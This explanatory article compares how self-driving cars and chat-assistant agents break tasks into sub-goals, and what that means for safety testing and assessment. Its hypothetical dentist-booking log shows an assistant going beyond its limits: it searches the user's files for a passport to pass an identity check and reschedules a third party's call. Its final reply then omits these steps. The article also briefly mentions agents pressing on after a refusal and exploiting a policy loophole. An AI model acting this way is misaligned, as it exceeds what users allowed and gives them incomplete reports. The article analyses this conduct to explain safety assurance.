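# Multistep reasoning agents in self-driving cars and chat assistants: how dividing a task into sub-goals changes safety assurance

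## What separates a multistep reasoning agent from a single-turn model?

A multistep reasoning agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces in the next. An older example is the self-driving car. To reach an address, its software keeps to a lane, merges, gives way and turns, and where it steers now affects what its cameras see a second later. A newer example is the chat assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of writing. These assistants at first only answered questions, but companies have since connected them to browsers, databases and payment systems so that they can also carry out tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this change.

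A single-turn model takes one input, returns one output and takes no further action. Examples include a program that labels a photograph and a language model that only answers a question. The difference between single-turn models and multistep agents matters most to the people who have to show that a system is safe, because much of machine learning testing was developed around single-turn models.

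### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a user types "suggest a hotel in Lisbon for the first weekend of May", and the model names one near the river. The advice may be poor, and the hotel may have closed last year, but the model hasn't booked anything. The user can check the suggestion or ignore it.

Now suppose the request is "book my trip to Lisbon". The assistant searches for flights, compares prices, buys a ticket, looks for a room, pays for it and sends a confirmation. It does each of these through a tool call, in which the language model requests an action and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This process differs from the first in four ways.

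A multistep agent's earlier decisions shape its later inputs. If the assistant buys the cheap flight that lands at 23:40, it next has to find a hotel whose desk is open after midnight. A different flight would have led to different search results and different later steps. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the system's own actions determine what it observes next. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in language-model agents, whose plans influence the world and therefore their later observations.

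The assistant also pursues aims that the user never stated. The user asked for a trip, not for the assistant to "find out whether this airline accepts my card" or "open an account with the hotel chain". These are sub-goals, intermediate aims that serve the goal the system received. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, attribute "self-generated goals" to agents, whereas a language model on its own has only the intent in its prompt. The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests, because the user still chooses the trip but no longer chooses how to arrange it. The agent's plan may include a step the user would have refused, such as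 opening a new credit card to get a discount.

An agent's actions can also take effect before the whole task is done. If an assistant buys a plane ticket and then can't find a hotel room, the user has paid for a flight to a city with nowhere to sleep. Text alone can cause harm too. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes a legal team that submitted a court filing with fictitious cases from ChatGPT, but the lawyers could have checked the text before filing it. When an assistant pays a bill, nobody can check the payment first unless the assistant's designers have included that step.

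Finally, a multistep agent's success depends on the combined result of all its steps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) states that end-to-end outcomes, rather than plausible text, define success in digital work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a booking example in its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even if the agent books both a flight and a hotel, the plan can fail because the flight lands the day after the hotel stay ends.

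### Where the boundary lies

Many current models reason at length before they answer. Asked for a hotel, such a model may write pages in which it splits the question into price, location and noise, considers one candidate, rejects it and settles on another. This text is called its stated reasoning, or chain of thought. Like a multistep agent's work, it contains sub-goals, and every sentence affects the next. But the model is still single-turn, because it takes one input and returns one output, and while writing it neither receives new information from outside nor changes anything there. If it is given a search tool, it becomes a multistep agent, even if the user still sees only one reply.

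Not everyone draws the line there, though Guo and colleagues do. They define an agent as a system that perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adapts to feedback, and this loop separates it from both a single model call and a fixed script. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) likewise reserves the word for systems that plan and take actions over multiple iterations. But *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that the terminology "has not yet converged" and adopts a minimal definition, under which any component that turns a prompt into a response is an agent, with or without tools. That definition includes both the long-reasoning model and the plain hotel-suggester. Osogami uses the broad textbook definition, anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and allows that uttering a word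 may be an action. A claim that an "agent" has passed a safety test therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the tester used.

### Grading agents by the length of their action sequences

One could ask how long a system acts without a person instead of drawing a sharp boundary. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, wants regulators to do this. Existing rules rely on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami objects that a training threshold leaves out the computation an agent performs while it works, which is the source of much of its ability. Counting that later computation would not help much, since several copies can run in parallel and one run can store results for the next.

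Osogami's proposal extends an agent's autonomy one action at a time. It calls an action sequence acceptable if it carries a low risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and strongly acceptable if that risk is very low. An agent may take T consecutive actions on its own once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length T−1 are strongly acceptable. After T actions, it must shut down or continue under human supervision. For example, an agent may take ten actions once there is enough evidence that all nine-action sequences are strongly acceptable, but it needs the same evidence for ten-action sequences before it may take eleven.

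Counting actions is useful because a series of harmless ones can gradually move the world into a state where another normally harmless action does damage. Developers can exclude plainly dangerous single actions in advance, but such a series is harder to rule out. No one can watch the whole of an open-ended environment for these states, whereas the agent's own actions are on record. Developers would submit to an authority the permitted actions, the maximum length of an unsupervised sequence, and evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami leaves open which actions should count. One suggestion is to count those with tangible effects outside the system, such as calls to other software, and to skip the individual words of a model's reasoning. The long-reasoning model would then have a count near zero, which seems right.

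The evidence this rule requires is harder to gather than it may sound. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20¹⁰ sequences of length ten, about ten trillion, and every further step multiplies the number by 20. In practice, "all sequences" has to mean a sample, which can easily miss a rare dangerous sequence. The length of a sequence also depends on what counts as one action. A driving program that issues ten steering commands a second issues a thousand in under two minutes, while one bank transfer can empty an account. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and claims only that the space of dangerous sequences grows with length. Osogami intends the proposal as a baseline for further work.

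Agents can also be graded on things other than how many steps they take. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which deals with AI regulation in Britain, mentions explicit human approval for certain types of action, which would catch the bank transfer at step one. *Agents of Chaos* applies Mirsky's six-level scale of autonomy, from L0 to L5. An agent at L2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, while one at L3 can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent email and ran commands on a computer, yet appeared to be at L2. Two agents could take equally long sequences of actions and still differ in this ability. Bensalem and colleagues limit how far an agent may go before a checkpoint, but they also set a level of autonomy and a list of permitted tools, and they tighten these limits when operating conditions get worse. Length seems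 more useful as one limit among several than as the measure of the whole agent.

### Fixed and self-set sub-goals

Systems also differ in where their sub-goals come from, which a count of actions doesn't show. When a self-driving car changes lane, it pursues a fixed sub-goal. Engineers defined the manoeuvre before release, and the software only chooses when and where to perform it. The engineers can therefore specify in advance what a safe lane change requires and test a great many of them. A self-set sub-goal is one the system forms while it works. For example, when the booking assistant finds that the flight lands late, it may set out to persuade the hotel to hold the room, and write to the manager with the user's name, flight number and telephone number. Because no engineer specified this sub-goal, none decided what such a message may disclose.

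Assistants also differ from one another in how their steps are chosen. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which program code sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow might write an outline, check it against some criteria and then write the document, always in that order. In programming, by contrast, the number of files to change depends on the task, so nobody can list the sub-tasks in advance.

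Where the sub-goals come from also affects what a regulator can do. Reed and colleagues observe that rules for technologies such as self-driving vehicles tend to focus on testing and certification before use, and that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in effect provides for a driving test. An examiner can set such a test because the activity is known. Agentic AI, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology that firms keep adapting to new applications.

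### A car that must stop for a pedestrian

Safety engineers distinguish a loss from the hazard that precedes it. If a car is driving along a country road and a person is crossing ahead, the loss to prevent is an injury or a death. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident together with "worst-case environment conditions". Here the hazard is that the car is closing on the pedestrian and has not begun to brake. The pedestrian may jump back in time, but the engineers cannot rely on that.

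A safety requirement states what a system must do to control a hazard. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote safety requirements for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that they built and ran in a simulator. Their top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses the hazard that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which can kill, although the driver can still brake. They needed "only if" because SMIRK might also brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

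The requirements then become more specific. The pedestrian-recognition component must identify pedestrians whenever radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and it may miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, whose method Borg and colleagues followed, insist on deriving such numerical requirements from the hazard. A figure such as 7% means nothing for safety unless it is tied to a particular vehicle on a particular kind of road.

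Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main product is a safety case, a structured argument for that conclusion, backed by evidence. The safety case for SMIRK includes 34 separate items of evidence, such as the requirements, the image data and the test results. Borg and colleagues remark that even a component for a very restricted setting led to a large safety case.

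### Why graded outputs do not add up to a safe agent

The pedestrian recogniser inside SMIRK is close to a single-turn model because it takes an image and returns a verdict. Testers can assess such a model by collecting inputs that resemble those of real use, grading each output and counting the failures. Anthropic describes single-turn tests of language models in the same terms, as a prompt, a response and grading logic. If 12 of 1,000 hotel suggestions from a chat assistant are bad, its failure rate is about 1.2%. That estimate describes the model accurately as long as people keep asking similar questions, though it does not cover what they do with the suggestions.

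A multistep agent's actions, by contrast, affect its later inputs. If sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action the agent takes in it, the next situation follows a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A tester who collects a thousand situations and grades the agent's response to each is running an open-loop test, in which the system's actions do not determine what it observes next. Some other driver, or an earlier version of the software, happened to reach those situations. The new agent's own actions may lead it into situations that the collection does not contain.

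SMIRK shows the effect on a small scale. When the car brakes, the distance to the pedestrian changes, and so does the next image. Borg and colleagues therefore tested the complete system in the simulator as well as grading images, noting that many safety violations do not show up when the model is tested alone. One of their requirements is that in 99% of half-second sequences of five consecutive images, the recogniser may not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. An error rate per image could not express this, because scattered misses and consecutive misses can produce the same rate.

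There is a further difficulty, which better sampling would not cure. The same output can be right at one step and wrong at another. Suppose the assistant pays €400 for the room, the payment page times out, and the assistant pays again. The second tool call is identical to the first, and a grader who sees either of them alone will pass it. Only the action log, the record of what the agent did step by step, reveals the double charge. In the other direction, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the policy, and had in fact reached a better solution for the user. (The airline might see it differently.)

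Single-step tests are still useful because an agent that fails them is unlikely to do well on a whole task. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it will do well. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which sixteen agents averaged 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behaviour safety. They do not treat the gap as proof, and the models tested are well behind current ones. They also argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, so a safety requirement has to cover sequences of steps that its writers did not foresee. For the booking assistant, the requirement might be that, whatever steps the agent takes, the payments in the action log never total more than the user approved, and the user ends up with either a flight and a room for matching dates or no charge.

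## How does a self-driving car divide a journey into sub-goals?

A self-driving car must turn a destination into commands to its steering, accelerator and brakes. In the classical design, engineers divide this work into several levels of planning, and each level turns the sub-goal it receives into something more detailed. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes four levels: route planning, a behavioural layer that chooses manoeuvres, motion planning that produces a trajectory, and feedback control that keeps the car on that trajectory. Other surveys use different names for much the same levels. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), for example, describes long-term mission planning, medium-term behavioural planning and short-term motion planning.

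Designs differ, so the time spans and update rates in this table are only typical magnitudes.

| Level | Input | Output | Time span | Update rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Destination, road map, sometimes live traffic | A sequence of roads and turns | The whole journey | At the start, and again after a closure or missed turn |
| Manoeuvre | Route, nearby road users, traffic rules | A choice such as "follow", "change lane" or "yield" | 5 to 15 seconds | A few times a second |
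| Trajectory | Manoeuvre, lane shape, expected movements of others | A path, with a speed at each point | 5 to 10 seconds | About 10 times a second |
| Control | Trajectory, measured position and speed | Steering, accelerator and brake commands | A fraction of a second | Tens of times a second or more |

The lower levels update faster because their problems change faster. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls route planning a static problem because it does not depend on moment-to-moment interaction with other traffic. Shortest-path algorithms solve it. The controller, however, has to correct errors that appear within a fraction of a second. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) traces these errors partly to inaccuracies in the software's mathematical model of the vehicle. For instance, a heavily loaded car on a wet road may turn less sharply than the model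 predicts.

Two further tasks, perception and prediction, run alongside the hierarchy. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar (laser ranging) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. The manoeuvre and trajectory levels depend on both, but neither task decides what the car does.

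### One left turn at every level

Suppose a car is driving on the right and has to turn left at a green light without an arrow. Engineers call this turn unprotected because oncoming traffic has priority. People are also crossing the side street the car will enter.

The route planner's sub-goal is to find a legal route to the destination, and its output at this junction is "left into Station Road". The planner has failed if Station Road is closed or the turn is forbidden, even if the car then drives perfectly.

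Perception has to detect everything that matters for the turn, including the colour of the light, the oncoming vehicles and the people at the crossing. It fails if it misses a motorcycle behind a van, or reports the right position for a car but the wrong speed. If it reports a car 80 metres away at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, prediction puts that car at the junction in about 5.7 seconds. The prediction fails if the driver speeds up, or if the car comes straight on when the software predicted it would turn off.

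To turn left, the behavioural layer pursues several sub-goals in sequence. It gets the car into the left-turn lane, moves it up to the waiting point, yields to oncoming traffic, goes when there is a long enough gap, and yields again to pedestrians in the side street. If the car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane and its engineers want a margin of 1.5 seconds, the gap must be at least 5.5 seconds. But if perception underestimates the oncoming car's speed, and that car is doing 60 km/h and arrives after 4.8 seconds, the margin shrinks to 0.8 seconds. The turn is then too tight even though the behavioural layer followed its rule. The layer can also fail by waiting through one green light after another, which would not appear in a count of collisions.

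Next, the trajectory planner needs a curve through the junction and a speed for every point on it. To choose the speeds, it can plot distance along the path against time. The oncoming car appears on this graph as a block covering the time it occupies the point where the two paths cross, and the self-driving car has to pass that point either before or after the block. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes this method in the driving software of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. The trajectory fails if it requires a tighter turn than the wheels allow, cuts across the cars waiting in the side street, or leaves the car standing in the oncoming lane because pedestrians are still on the crossing.

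Finally, the controller converts the curve into steering and pedal commands. It fails if the car strays from the plan by more than the planner allowed for. If the tyres slip and the car clears the oncoming lane half a second late, it loses a third of its 1.5-second margin.

A planner sometimes works through a lower level before deciding at a higher one. Baidu's planner, for example, works out the best trajectory for each candidate lane before choosing a lane. An engineer trying to learn why the car changed lanes would have to look at the rejected trajectories as well as the one it followed.

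### End-to-end models

The interfaces between levels also lose information. If perception passes on only "pedestrian, 12 metres, standing", the planner can't use the fact that the person was looking at a phone. End-to-end models avoid these narrow interfaces by mapping sensor data directly to the vehicle's motion. Engineers train the neural networks in these models together, so training determines what information passes from one part to the next. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the industry increasingly favours this approach.

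Tesla is one of the companies that moved away from modular driving code, and it scrapped its own. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that the modular code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla's competitor Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task.

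Some sub-goals remain. The model still needs directions, so its inputs usually include some form of route. NVIDIA measured the average distance between the path a human driver took over the next six seconds and the closest of six predicted paths. For its smallest reasoning model, this distance was 0.96 metres without route information and 0.79 metres with it.

End-to-end models remove the intermediate levels. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, such a model receives images and perhaps the instruction "turn left", and outputs a trajectory. No part of the software has to output "yield" or a required gap of 5.5 seconds. If the car waits, engineers can measure how long, but they can't tell from the trajectory whether it was waiting for the oncoming car or copying a stationary vehicle beside it.

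### Alpamayo: decisions written as text

Some researchers have tried to restore the missing level using language. Agent-Driver, an early example from 2023, used a language model and tool calls to plan the drive. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a more recent family of vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, can produce text about them, and output a trajectory or control command.

The version in *Alpamayo-R1* takes video from two forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. An encoder turns each image into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The tokens go to the language backbone, Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images of the physical world. The backbone then writes a short account of what the car should do and why, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. In one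 example, which mentions traffic cones, the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". Each account links one main decision to its causes. This can fit in one sentence, though many of the published examples run to two or three.

A separate component, the action expert, generates the trajectory. This smaller network draws on the backbone's internal record of the images, the car's motion and the text. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five or ten steps, a technique called flow matching. If *a* is the current draft, *o* the observations and *c* the written account, each step computes

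*a*ₙₑw = *a* + δ · *v*(*a*, *o*, *c*)

where δ is the step size and *v* is the correction that the network outputs. The result is 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Simple equations of motion convert these into positions. The next speed, for example, is the current speed plus 0.1 seconds times the acceleration. This keeps the path physically smooth, but it doesn't keep the path clear of other cars.

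The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a professional graphics card, just under the 100 milliseconds that the paper gives as the usual limit. Writing 40 tokens of text took 70 of those milliseconds. A version that produced only a trajectory took 29 milliseconds.

### Do the decisions come from a closed list?

In NVIDIA's training data, driving decisions come from a closed list. Seven concern speed, such as following the vehicle ahead, yielding, or searching for a gap, and eight concern sideways movement, such as changing lane, turning, or aborting a manoeuvre. Each clip is labelled with at most one decision of each kind, which allows 72 combinations, counting "none" as an option for each. A clip of a left turn might be labelled "yield" and "turn", with an oncoming car as the cause. The list of causes is open, so labellers can add new kinds when needed.

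On the road, however, Alpamayo's backbone generates ordinary text. Training makes a manoeuvre outside the data's fixed list of sub-goals unlikely, but can't rule one out. A classical behavioural layer, by contrast, can only choose among the options in its code.

### How NVIDIA trained it

In the first of three training stages, NVIDIA taught the backbone to express trajectories as 128 special tokens, two for each of the 64 time steps, and taught the action expert to generate the same trajectories as continuous numbers. This let the backbone learn text and motion in one sequence, while the faster action expert generated the trajectories on the road. If the backbone had to generate the trajectory itself, the process would take 312 milliseconds.

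In the second stage, the model learned to imitate Chain of Causation labels from a collection of 700,000 video segments. To keep hindsight out of these labels, NVIDIA had human labellers first mark possible causes in the two seconds of video before a decision. The labellers then used the next six seconds to record what the car did, and they could cite only causes they had already marked. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, while large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest.

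The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for the same scene, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. One part of the score was another model's grade for the text, from 0 to 5. A second part was 1 if the text and the trajectory described the same behaviour, and 0 if they did not or if the software could not match the text to the closed list. Training therefore also favoured text that stayed within the list. Rewarding agreement does not establish that the text controls the trajectory. The last part of the score penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from a human driver's path.

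The written account improved driving, though by how much is uncertain. In difficult recorded scenes, the best predicted path was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without text. NVIDIA also ran 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them with text and 17% without. It came too close to another road user in 3% with text and 4% without, but one percentage point is less than one scenario out of 75. When NVIDIA left out close encounters from behind, for which the car wasn't responsible, the average distance between incidents was 0.87 kilometres with text and 0.86 without. The other road users in these simulations followed recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

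### Teachers and models for the car

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets. It released the model as Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, but did not offer it as software for vehicles. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as teachers. In a process called distillation, developers use a teacher's outputs to train a smaller model, which they put in the car. Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each have about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

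Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released on 4 August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and is also a teacher model. It needs about 70 gigabytes of memory with seven cameras, according to NVIDIA (2026), while the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 64 gigabytes. NVIDIA also expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this arrangement. It gives the model away and sells the chips that run the smaller versions, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*.

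Alpamayo 2 Super can also output its decision as a separate label, such as "yield", "change lanes" or "stop". NVIDIA calls these labels meta-actions, though the 2025 paper used that term for momentary movements such as "steer left". A conventional planner can use the label as input, and checking software can compare it with the shape of the trajectory. NVIDIA tested the labels on 94,000 clips, using a measure of overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. The model scored 75 for sideways movement, 74 for lanes and 62 for speed, the group that includes stopping and yielding, which matter most in the left turn.

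NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version meant to run in a car, on 10 November 2026 in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*. Its backbone has only 2 billion parameters, and it writes its reasoning only when needed, which saves computation during routine driving. An AI-generated summary accompanying the announcement gives the delay from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor. If that figure is right, the delay is longer than the 99 milliseconds that the 2025 paper reported on different hardware.

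### Waymo's design

Waymo combines end-to-end training with explicit intermediate outputs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model with two parts that interpret the scene. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for rapid reactions. A vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, handles rare situations that need more interpretation. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

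Both parts feed Waymo's World Decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car. The parts exchange learned numerical representations, as in an end-to-end model, and Waymo can train them all together. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that people and ordinary software can read. The full model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo distils it into a smaller one with a similar structure.

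The language component therefore has a smaller role than in Alpamayo. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. These models supply "hints", while the faster path through the sensor encoder controls the car from moment to moment.

A separate validation layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent but also describes it as AI-based, so it may have weaknesses from its training. In the 2025 account, the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validation. If the validation layer relies on those signals to identify what is on the road, a motorcycle that the foundation model missed could be missing from both the plan and the check.

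Waymo presents this design as safer than a single end-to-end system. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't start over after a mistake. He is describing his competitors' approach, however, and Understanding AI argues that the gap between Waymo and Tesla is smaller than people assume. Waymo's trajectories also come from a learned model, so the clearest differences are Waymo's readable outputs and separate check.

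### What an outside assessor can inspect

A regulator or independent laboratory can inspect a sub-goal only if the software outputs it and the company hands over the record. A modular design gives the assessor the most to inspect. For the left turn, this includes the route, the detected objects, their predicted paths, the decision to yield or go, the trajectory and the control commands. If the car turned in front of a motorcycle, the assessor can tell from the log whether perception missed the motorcycle or the behavioural layer accepted too short a gap.

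With a purely end-to-end model, the assessor can examine the route, if there is one, and the trajectory or control commands. Software can still infer manoeuvres from the motion, and NVIDIA uses rule-based detectors to do this when labelling its own data. But the motion may not show why the car made a manoeuvre, since it may slow for a shadow exactly as it would for a pedestrian.

Alpamayo 2 Super adds the written decision and its causes, the meta-action and, on request, boxes around objects in the images. An assessor can check whether "yield to the oncoming car" was the right decision and whether the trajectory slows down. But the text mentions only what bears on the decision, so if it omits a motorcycle, the assessor can't tell from the text whether the model detected it. Alpamayo 2 Edge produces no text during some of the drive, and a carmaker could distil a model that never produces any.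 NVIDIA has published the weights of its Alpamayo teacher models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them on new test scenes without asking the company.

Waymo's system outputs objects, road layout, predictions and trajectories in a form that people can read, and the validation layer's results could be logged too. The company's two posts don't mention any output that names a manoeuvre, such as "yield". An assessor might therefore be able to confirm that the car had detected the motorcycle, but have to infer from the trajectory that the car had decided to go first. Inspecting these outputs would need Waymo's cooperation, because the company has not released the model.

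## How does a chat assistant divide a request into sub-goals?

In most chat assistants that carry out tasks, a language model picks a step, receives the result and then picks the next step. These assistants have no fixed levels of planning, whereas a self-driving car's designers decide in advance how many levels it has. The model's sub-goals may appear in text it writes for itself or in instructions it sends to other models, but sometimes no person can see them.

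### The agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, describes how the model handles a request in a loop. Software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. If it made tool calls, it replies again once it has the results. Each such round is called a turn. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the user receives that reply.

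In the guide's example, a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a code file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it only writes text, telling the user that the bug is fixed. The user did not ask the model to run the tests before changing anything.

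OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same kind of loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, calls it the agent's core logic. An agent that operates a browser, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, can work this way too. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the results are new views of the page.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The loop itself does not test whether the task is finished. By default, Anthropic's software limits neither the number of turns nor the cost, but developers can cap either. With a cap of two tool-using turns, the model in the example would have read the files but changed nothing.

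Developers can also approve some tools in advance, block others, or have the software ask a person each time. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, and Anthropic notes that it typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't proceed. The model may therefore keep pursuing a sub-goal after a user refuses one step toward it.

### Moving a dentist appointment

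Suppose a user gives an assistant access to email, files, a calendar and a browser, then types "move my dentist appointment to an afternoon next week". The action log might look like this, with two columns added to show each step's purpose.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Sub-goal | Did the user state it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search email for "dentist" | Appointment this Thursday at 10:00, with a link to the booking page | Find the appointment | Implied |
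| 2 | Read next week's calendar | Tuesday afternoon is free; call with Ana on Thursday at 17:00 | Avoid a clash | Implied |
| 3 | Open the booking page | The page asks for a date of birth | Reach the clinic's system | Implied |
| 4 | Search the user's files | A scanned passport contains the date of birth | Get past the identity check | **No** |
| 5 | Enter the date and list free slots | Tuesday 15:30 and Thursday 16:30; one booking per patient | Find an afternoon slot | Yes |
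| 6 | Cancel this Thursday's appointment | Cancelled | Make room for a new booking | Implied |
| 7 | Book Tuesday 15:30 | Another patient has just taken it | Book an afternoon slot | Yes |
| 8 | Book Thursday 16:30 | Booked | Book an afternoon slot | Yes |
| 9 | Move the call with Ana to 18:00 | The calendar emails Ana the new time | Remove the clash | **No** |

The assistant then replies, "Your dentist appointment is now next Thursday at 16:30." This is true, but it leaves out that the assistant opened a passport scan and rearranged someone else's evening. (Agents have taken unauthorised actions with far worse results than a late phone call.)

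A real log would contain the tool calls and their results, but it would contain the sub-goals only if the model had written a line of explanation before each call. Otherwise, a reader would have to guess them. Step 4, the search through the user's files for a passport, is easy to interpret because it comes right after step 3. It would be much harder to explain if twenty other steps had come between them.

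Permission settings might not have helped either. If the user had approved calendar changes in advance to avoid constant questions, the assistant would have carried out step 9 without asking. Another user might have been glad to have the call moved. The same tool call can serve a wanted or an unwanted sub-goal, and a rule that mentions only the tool applies equally to both.

### Written plans

A model can also write down its sub-goals before it starts. Claude Code has tools that let the model create a task list and update it as it works. It also has a plan mode, in which the model explores and proposes changes but can't edit the user's program files without approval. If the proposal includes replacing the whole login system to fix one bug, the user can object before the model changes anything.

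However, the loop does not force the next tool call to match the list. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, each with the state in which the agent takes it. A list entry such as "find a free slot" specifies neither, so someone who approves the list has approved the sub-goals without seeing the steps.

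A chat assistant often doesn't list its sub-goals. Claude Code gives some models its task-tracking tools only if the developer opts in. The model may still work out its sub-goals in its stated reasoning, but a separate setting controls whether the developer's application receives that text. With both switched off, a person following the work sees files opening and commands running, but no written statement of their purpose.

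### A lead model with helpers

When one model hands part of a task to another, it has to put the sub-goal into words. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial product that worked this way. When a user asked a question, a lead model planned the research and created helper models, called subagents, to search for different parts of the answer at the same time. Each subagent ran its own search loop and returned its findings. The lead model then decided whether to create more subagents or finish, and a separate agent matched the claims in the final report to their sources.

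At first the lead model gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead model give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also limited the number of helpers, because early versions had created 50 for simple questions. The new instructions called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four helpers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

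On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 agent leading Claude Sonnet 4 helpers outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

That figure should be read with caution, partly because the company wrote the test. The group of agents also used more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the group used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on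 the problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from dividing the task well.

The division also made the system harder to control. The lead model couldn't redirect its helpers while they worked and had to wait for the whole group to finish. Small changes to the lead model could alter the helpers' behaviour in ways the engineers didn't predict. Two runs of the same question could take different routes to a good answer, so the engineers couldn't grade a run against a list of correct steps.

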